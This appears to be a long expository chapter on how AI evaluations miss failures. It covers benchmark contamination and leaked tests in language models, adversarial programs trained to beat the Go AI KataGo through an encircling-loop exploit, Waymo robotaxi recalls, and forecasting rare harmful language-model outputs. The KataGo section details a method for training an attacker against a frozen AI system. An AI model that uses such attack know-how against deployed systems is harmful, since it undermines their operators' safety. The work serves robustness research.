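Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study in which Srivastava and colleagues turned mathematics problems into programs that generate new numbers for every test. The study found signs of severe overfitting even in leading models. Altered questions test a narrower range of problems than new ones, because each is still a version of an existing problem.

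A lower score on altered questions can mean that a model memorised the original answers or that its skill is brittle and depends on details such as the wording. The model's wrong answers can help distinguish these causes. One GSM8k problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 624, but it becomes 832 if a tester changes the letter to 4 pages. A model that still answers 624 has probably memorised the problem, while one that gives a different wrong number is more likely to have made a reasoning mistake.

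If a model fails some tasks it had passed and passes others it had failed when the tasks are reworded, that suggests brittleness. In *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), researchers reworded hardware-design tasks without changing their meaning, and three models' scores changed by between −2 and +6 points. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 failed 4% that it had passed before the rewording, but its score rose by 2 points, so it must have passed 6% that it had previously failed. Memorisation would not explain those new passes.

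Recent coding agents show larger drops. According to the research group Epoch AI, the DeepSWE benchmark has 113 programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpret the drops as a sign of overfitting to the original tasks, but the drops could also mean that the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE's release would help settle this, as testing the two older models did for GSM1k.

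### Evidence of leaked tests

A model's output sometimes shows directly that it has seen a test. Qin and colleagues gave four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

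Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place among the four models to last. Two of the others lost less than 2 points, and MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.

This correction is too harsh to serve as an estimate of skill, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The published figures make it possible to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not reproduce:

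| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Original score | Score with those items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | about 100% |

ERNIE did almost as well on these items as on the whole test. It may really be good at them, or it may have seen them in training without reproducing them. There was clearly a leak, but only new questions like those in GSM1k could measure how much it raised the scores.

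Agents can also reveal knowledge of a test's hidden grading rules. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. For a task about harmonising a melody, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions do not mention them. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model could have guessed them. In an earlier experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model they tested kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as a guess.

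### Replacing a worn-out benchmark

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a set of 500 real software bugs. For some of the bugs, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or details of the description. OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

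The two problems have opposite effects on scores. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not.

The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, had fewer signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish audits, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This seems sensible, since readers cannot tell from a single score how much leaks have raised it or broken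 tasks have lowered it.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone does not make a test uncontaminated. Developers also tend to make new versions harder, which makes scores difficult to compare across versions. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, dropping from third of six models to last. The change in ranking contrasts with ImageNet and could reflect overfitting to the old version, but it could equally mean that SWE-2 is worse at large tasks.

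### What an accurate average leaves out

Even a new, uncontaminated test can miss a condition under which a model fails, and including that condition may not help if it is rare. Suppose two models are both about 90% accurate, but one always fails under a condition that comes up once in a test of 10,000 items. That failure lowers its score by 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone can easily move the score by half a point. Developers could rebuild the test every year and still see no difference between the models.

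A test rebuilt by the original method also repeats any gaps in that method. A second test from the archive that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used would probably also consist mostly of collapsed lungs already treated with chest drains, and the classifier's overall score would be about as high as before. The agreement between the two scores would rule out adaptive overfitting, but the classifier would still miss many of the untreated patients.

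## Superhuman Go programs: a failure region that self-play did not reveal

A rebuilt test can repeat the gaps of the original, and training can also repeat gaps when a program generates its own examples. KataGo was the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It had become far stronger than any human by playing against itself, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that beginners can beat.

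In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### What self-play teaches

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo learns from games against itself, using a neural network and a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates the probability of each next move and the chance of winning. The search then examines possible continuations one position at a time. On its own turn, it explores the move c with the highest value of

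V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result after the move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N is the number of positions examined so far, n(c) is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has examined little. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search favours and the results of the games.

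Self-play corrects mistakes that the program's own games expose. If neither side ever builds a certain kind of position, the network gets almost no examples of it, and its estimates there can be badly wrong without making it lose any games. Ordinary opponents rarely build such positions either, so wins against them are weak evidence of how the program would handle one. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers a tiny fraction of Go's approximately 10^172 possible positions.

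### Training an opponent to find the failure

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn from the games.
2. They gave the attacker a network with random starting values, which encouraged it to explore unusual strategies, and had it play against the frozen copy.
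3. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. They trained the attacker only on its own moves.
5. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more visits.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal values. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked premature passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

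When they repeated the training against the patched version, they found a more serious failure. The new attacker also beat the original KataGo, even with far more search than it needs to outplay the best humans:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but the attacker did not become good at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank.

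People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### The encircling group

The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside or some of the stones outside, and a human who has played for a few months might find the right move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the whole loop, often by just one move.

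More search helps KataGo if it reveals the coming capture while KataGo can still prevent it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. But when they trained an attacker against more search, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 for an earlier attacker. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

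The loop itself seems to trigger the error. The team made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the true state of the game, but it drastically changed the estimates that many versions of KataGo produced.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information would return to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, making the group look much safer than it is. This method would work on almost every group in normal play, which would explain why self-play did not correct it. Wang and colleagues found that completing the loop strongly changed the activity of a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and that later training on such positions changed the same parts. These findings show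 where the loop affects the network, but they do not confirm that the network double-counts liberties.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. People have also used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. All these programs learn in a similar way, so an independently trained program might not have been a reliable check on KataGo.

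### Three attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair by training new attackers against each.

To train KataGo on known failures, Wu began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with loops, and later increased the share. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

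By December 2023, KataGo had been learning from such positions for a year, but Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 visits. They also found another failure, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games at 512 visits, but won much less often when KataGo searched more.

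Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the attackers' win rates fell to 3% and 0% at the same numbers of visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker, which built larger loops and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo, but it began as a copy of an earlier attacker that had taken about 3,400 GPU-days to train.

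**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained to beat the updated KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

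Finding new failures took far more compute than fixing known ones. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114.

The vulnerable programs whose code is public all use convolutional networks, and the others probably do too. These networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so they might be especially bad at recognising a large loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two out of three games against professionals, but a newly trained attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits.

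The transformer made the same kind of error even on a small 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black should win, after 512 visits it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team changed one stone to break the loop, White's chance fell to 1.7%. The transformer's error is good evidence that convolution is not the sole cause, although a deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network handles loops better than a similar convolutional network but is still vulnerable.

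### Measuring a repair twice

The results look very different depending on which attacker tests the repair:

| Repair | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 0% (1,600 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) |
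| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The May 2024 comparison is the cleanest because only the attacker changes, while the program and its number of visits stay the same. In the other rows, KataGo or the transformer searched more against the new attacker, which should have made the program harder to beat.

A developer who retested only with earlier attackers would conclude that every repair had nearly worked. The low figure for the transformer is not evidence of a repair, since the original attacker also won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are convolutional. Developers should therefore report both how the repaired system does on known failures and how it does against a new search aimed at it. The same applies to Waymo's repeated repairs to its robotaxis.

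The repairs helped, but they overfit to known failures. Attackers generally needed more training to beat the repaired versions, and some failed when those versions had more search. But KataGo had learned to handle particular loops without learning the general rule. Human players saw the new loops as minor variations on the old ones, and the same defence worked against all of them.

A new search can also miss a failure. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the version of KataGo from the ninth round, without using the attackers from earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where further training brought little improvement. The ninth attacker won 59% at 4,096 visits, but from the two new searches alone, the repair would have seemed to work at that level. A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore include how much computing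 the search used and where it started, and several different searches are better than one.

More recent work has found the same pattern outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining it on successful attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks at the main weak point fell by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point.

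Tseng and colleagues suggested that training a whole population of different players might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Both methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent that learns, but a newly trained attacker still beat all of these players more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. These results make the methods a less promising remedy for Go programs, though they don't show that the methods would fail in Go.

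### Whether a trained opponent is a fair test

A trained opponent is arguably not a natural operating condition. Most people use KataGo to practise or analyse games, and the loops are very rare in normal play. The attacker also played far more games against a frozen copy of the program than an ordinary opponent could.

The experiment establishes that the failure region exists, but the objection is right that the attacker's 97% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo makes this mistake for its usual users. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness during that time.

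The condition also became easier to reach once people knew about it. Pelrine needed no special access to the programs, and other players soon used the strategy too. When someone benefits from making a system fail, its past failure rate is a poor guide to its future failure rate, because an opponent can choose the rare condition every time.

Self-play can also miss conditions that arise without an attacker. In one of the transformer's games against professionals, Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. The program made a mistake, fell behind and lost. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developer fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained the transformer. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game, and the program won.

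## Waymo's robotaxis: failure conditions found on the road

Ordinary traffic eventually produces the conditions in which driverless taxis fail, so researchers don't have to train an opponent to find them, as they had to with KataGo. The recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed since late 2025 are a detailed public record of these conditions and of what happened after each repair.

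### How far a car must drive to prove itself

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

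Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a record with no injuries becomes informative sooner. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles would be enough.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required. At their recent pace, the cars would have passed that total in July. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not directly test Kalra and Paddock's claim.

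Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Chance can strongly affect so small a count, but the true rate is unlikely to be more than a sixth of the human rate. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less common.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures are limited because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Crash rates also leave out failures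 that don't cause a crash, which include most of those behind Waymo's recent recalls.

### Counting evidence from before the road

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only miles driven on the road. Before a car carries passengers, its developers know something about it from its design, simulations and test tracks. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that the calculation should include this knowledge.

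Assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference make only a few statements that they can defend, then assume the worst about everything else. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require them to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody could justify.

Suppose that assessors are 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic assumption that fits this statement is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human one and a 10% chance that it is just above the human one. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

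confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where θ is their initial confidence (0.9), p is the human fatality rate and ε is a tenth of it. The result reaches 95% after 76 million miles, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. (The comparison is rough, because the two methods define confidence differently.) If the assessors start with only 50% confidence, they need 300 million miles, which is slightly more than Kalra and Paddock require.

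The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on how well the assessors can justify their initial confidence. Simulations of many dangerous manoeuvres could help justify it, though only for the conditions they include. Both calculations also assume a constant failure rate, but Waymo regularly changes its software, and one such change led to its school-bus recall.

### School buses and a change elsewhere in the software

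In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

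Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature was not new, and it had not caused the problem before. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. The failure then happened as follows:

1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
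2. Using the new predictions, the software wrongly calculated that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature gave moving out of the way priority over staying still.
4. The car drove on while the bus was still showing its stop signals.

The failure emerged from the interaction of two parts. The feature was useful when a car really was blocking a bus, and the failure appeared only when the feature received the new predictions. Testing either part alone could easily have missed it. The software version was therefore one of the operating conditions, along with the bus and its signals.

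The release also shows why past mileage can be weak evidence about new software. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. No number of encounters with school buses during those miles could have revealed a failure that the next version introduced.

The first known event was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. The company validated a repair and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall in December, after the repair. Waymo owns the cars and updates their software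 itself, so no cars had to be returned.

### School buses after the repair

The incidents continued, and by early January 2026 Austin's school district had counted 20 that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. It lists 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

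The repair may still have had an effect. Most of the fleet had the faulty software for only about two months, while incidents after the repair had much longer to accumulate. The fleet was also driving more. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and the company's totals for March and June 2026 imply nearly four million. A fair comparison would use how often a car that encountered a stopped school bus drove past it, but that figure is not public.

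Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post, quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

At least one incident after the repair had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

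Correcting the priority rule could not have prevented this, because the car was correctly waiting when a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Tests of the driving software alone would miss the failure, since the assistant is also part of the system. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, but a fleet can repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions arise. One update can also change the whole fleet, which is not possible with Austin's human drivers.

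### Flooded roads

Waymo's next recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The software recognised the floodwater but responded to it wrongly, so a test that measured only recognition would have counted this encounter as a success. The recall applies to higher-speed roads, where stopping can be dangerous, so a rule that works on a quiet street may not work there. This might explain the failure, but the recall report does not give a cause.

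The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus failure, which came with one release, this one may have been present for years before a car encountered the combination of water and road that triggered it. Such encounters become more likely as the fleet drives more miles. A failure that occurs on average once in ten million miles would appear about every five weeks at two million miles a week, and twice as often at four million.

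On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (May 2026) describes this as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had the most trouble with freeway construction zones. The earlier events below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones mainly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

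| Date in 2026 | Event or response |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs saying that the ramps were closed |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it improves the cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
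| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs a software repair, and freeway driving resumes from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving takes effect |
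| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The 13 events in April and May followed two patterns. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said one car became erratic as it approached where several lanes merged.

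The June repair addressed both patterns. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways after the November events. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective actions, and an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing freeway traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The California halt was the company's second to freeway rides in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California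 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

In the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesperson says that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5. This may be a separate event from the three entries on November 9, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters because November 5 was before the latest update and November 9 was after it.

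At least 15 of the 24 events in the two recalls happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same road layout, so one closure can cause several events. The 24 events are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

### Who found the failures

The fifth recall in this record involves police hand signals, and Waymo filed it on the same day as the second freeway recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing a repair on November 6.

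Including this one, the recalls give five conditions. The last column is a judgement about what testers could reasonably have anticipated.

| Condition | How it came to light | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus, new prediction software | Waymo's monitoring, television footage, a school district's records and police citations | The bus was; the effect of the new software was harder to predict but suitable for a repeat test |
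| Floodwater on a faster road | One event in service, with nobody in the car | Yes |
| Planned freeway closure | Events in service, reviewed by Waymo | Yes |
| Closed lane beside other freeway hazards | Events in service, reviewed by Waymo | Each part was; the combination was harder |
| Traffic officer temporarily obstructed | A collision | The officer was; the obstruction was harder |

All five failures were found on the road. Waymo may have found and fixed many others in simulation, and those would not need a recall, so the recall record can't be used to work out how often its tests succeed. But the five recalls show that the tests can miss failures that happen in familiar conditions.

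Outside observers helped most in finding the school bus failures. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes footage that an Atlanta television station broadcast in September 2025, and NHTSA opened its first investigation after a media report of an incident there. NHTSA had one incident on file then, but judged from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been others. In Austin, the bus in the NTSB's investigation carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Few other road hazards have cameras recording the cars that mishandle them, so similar failures around those hazards may be easier to miss.

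School buses, floods and roadworks belong on any tester's list for an American city, but they also need to be tested in combination with other factors, because most of these failures depended on a second one, such as the road's speed or a new software version. Covering arrays can include such pairs if testers think to make both factors columns in the table. To catch failures caused by software changes, developers can rerun a fixed set of old scenarios on every release. A simulated bus that keeps its stop arm out for a realistic time would probably have revealed the fault in the August release, provided that the simulator reproduced whatever made the new predictions wrong.

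### Withdrawing from a condition

After the flood and the freeway events, Waymo's first response was to stop driving in the conditions concerned. This narrows the cars' operational design domain and reduces the failure rate without changing how they drive:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

p(x) is how often condition x occurs in use, and f(x) is the chance that the car fails in that condition. A software repair is meant to lower f(x). Withdrawing the cars from condition x lowers p(x), ideally to zero, and works even if engineers do not yet understand why they fail.

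Withdrawing service is a good interim remedy because it can take effect the same day, as it did after the flood, but the operator must recognise the condition in advance. Waymo can identify a freeway from a map, so withdrawing from all freeways is reliable. Flooding is harder to recognise, because weather controls and maps may not account for a blocked drain. Closed lanes are harder still if crews move the cones during the night.

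An operator that cannot identify exactly when its system fails has to stop using it in a wider range of conditions. Waymo withdrew from all freeways because it could not reliably avoid the closed lanes, though it has no reason to think that its cars fail on every mile. Passengers lose the faster routes, and the company stops collecting evidence about how its cars behave on freeways. To test a later repair, it must rely on simulation and test tracks or return to the freeways with some remaining risk.

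The school-bus recall relied on a software repair alone. School buses run at fairly predictable times, so Waymo could also have kept its cars off the busiest bus routes during those hours. That would have inconvenienced passengers, but the cars would have met fewer school buses while the company checked whether the repair worked.

### Whether the repairs overfitted

Waymo's repairs may have been too specific to past incidents, and the freeway events are the best evidence of this. After Waymo responded to cars driving past closure signs, other cars drove between cones within a month. Waymo then repaired the software for both patterns, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Similarly, KataGo's developer trained the program on known loops, but it remained vulnerable to new ones.

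The comparison with Go is imperfect because the Go researchers could keep a repaired program fixed and change only the attacker. Waymo's mileage, software and roads could all have changed between June and October, and the second recall included sixth-generation vehicles that the first did not. The second recall lists events only from October 1, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If none occurred in between, the June repair may have worked until a later software release or an unfamiliar kind of closure made it fail.

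The November 6 update is also weak evidence of overfitting. It was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, which suggests that it worked at least partly by avoiding them. If the three entries on November 9 did come after the update, the cause may have been Waymo's incomplete information about closures rather than software that had learned to handle only particular examples.

Waymo described its November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". There is some support for this account. The company recalled its fleet over a flood that injured nobody, reported no collisions from the closed-lane events, and stopped driving on freeways outside California without being ordered to. A less careful operator might have issued fewer recalls. Waymo's cars also have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the streets where it has made the comparison, and the recalls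 don't contradict that.

But a low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles does not resolve the DMV's concern about workers and equipment behind the cones, because the cars can still be unreliable in one kind of place. The average is much more useful to a passenger choosing how to cross a city than to someone repairing a freeway at night.

The record weakly supports overfitting as an explanation for the freeway failures. The evidence is weaker still for the school bus failures, because in the best-documented incident after the repair, the car waited correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could test the explanation by setting aside some closure layouts and bus encounters before engineers begin a repair, then running the old and new software on them. If the new software did much better on the incidents that prompted the repair but little better on the cases set aside,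 the repair would have overfitted.

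## Language models at deployment scale: forecasting failures too rare to observe

Waymo learned about its cars' failures from a few dozen events on the road. Developers of language models have more reason to estimate failures before release, because usage accumulates much faster. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

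A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. For example, one oddly worded request in a million might get a harmful answer every time. A failure can also be rare because the output is rare. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same ordinary request might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Testers can look for rare inputs by trying more prompts, but they will find rare outputs only by repeating the same prompt many times.

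### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Anthropic forecasts how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be. They start from the probability p that a query elicits the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than recording whether the model failed, because a query that got a refusal may still have come close to getting something worse. The method works as follows:

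1. Testers draw queries at random from the same source as the queries in deployment.
2. They estimate p for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer from the model's token probabilities.
3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. They take the ten highest scores and assign each a rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as about one in 1,000 and the tenth highest as about one in 100.
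5. They fit a straight line to the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the rarity on the other.
6. They extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score there back into a probability.

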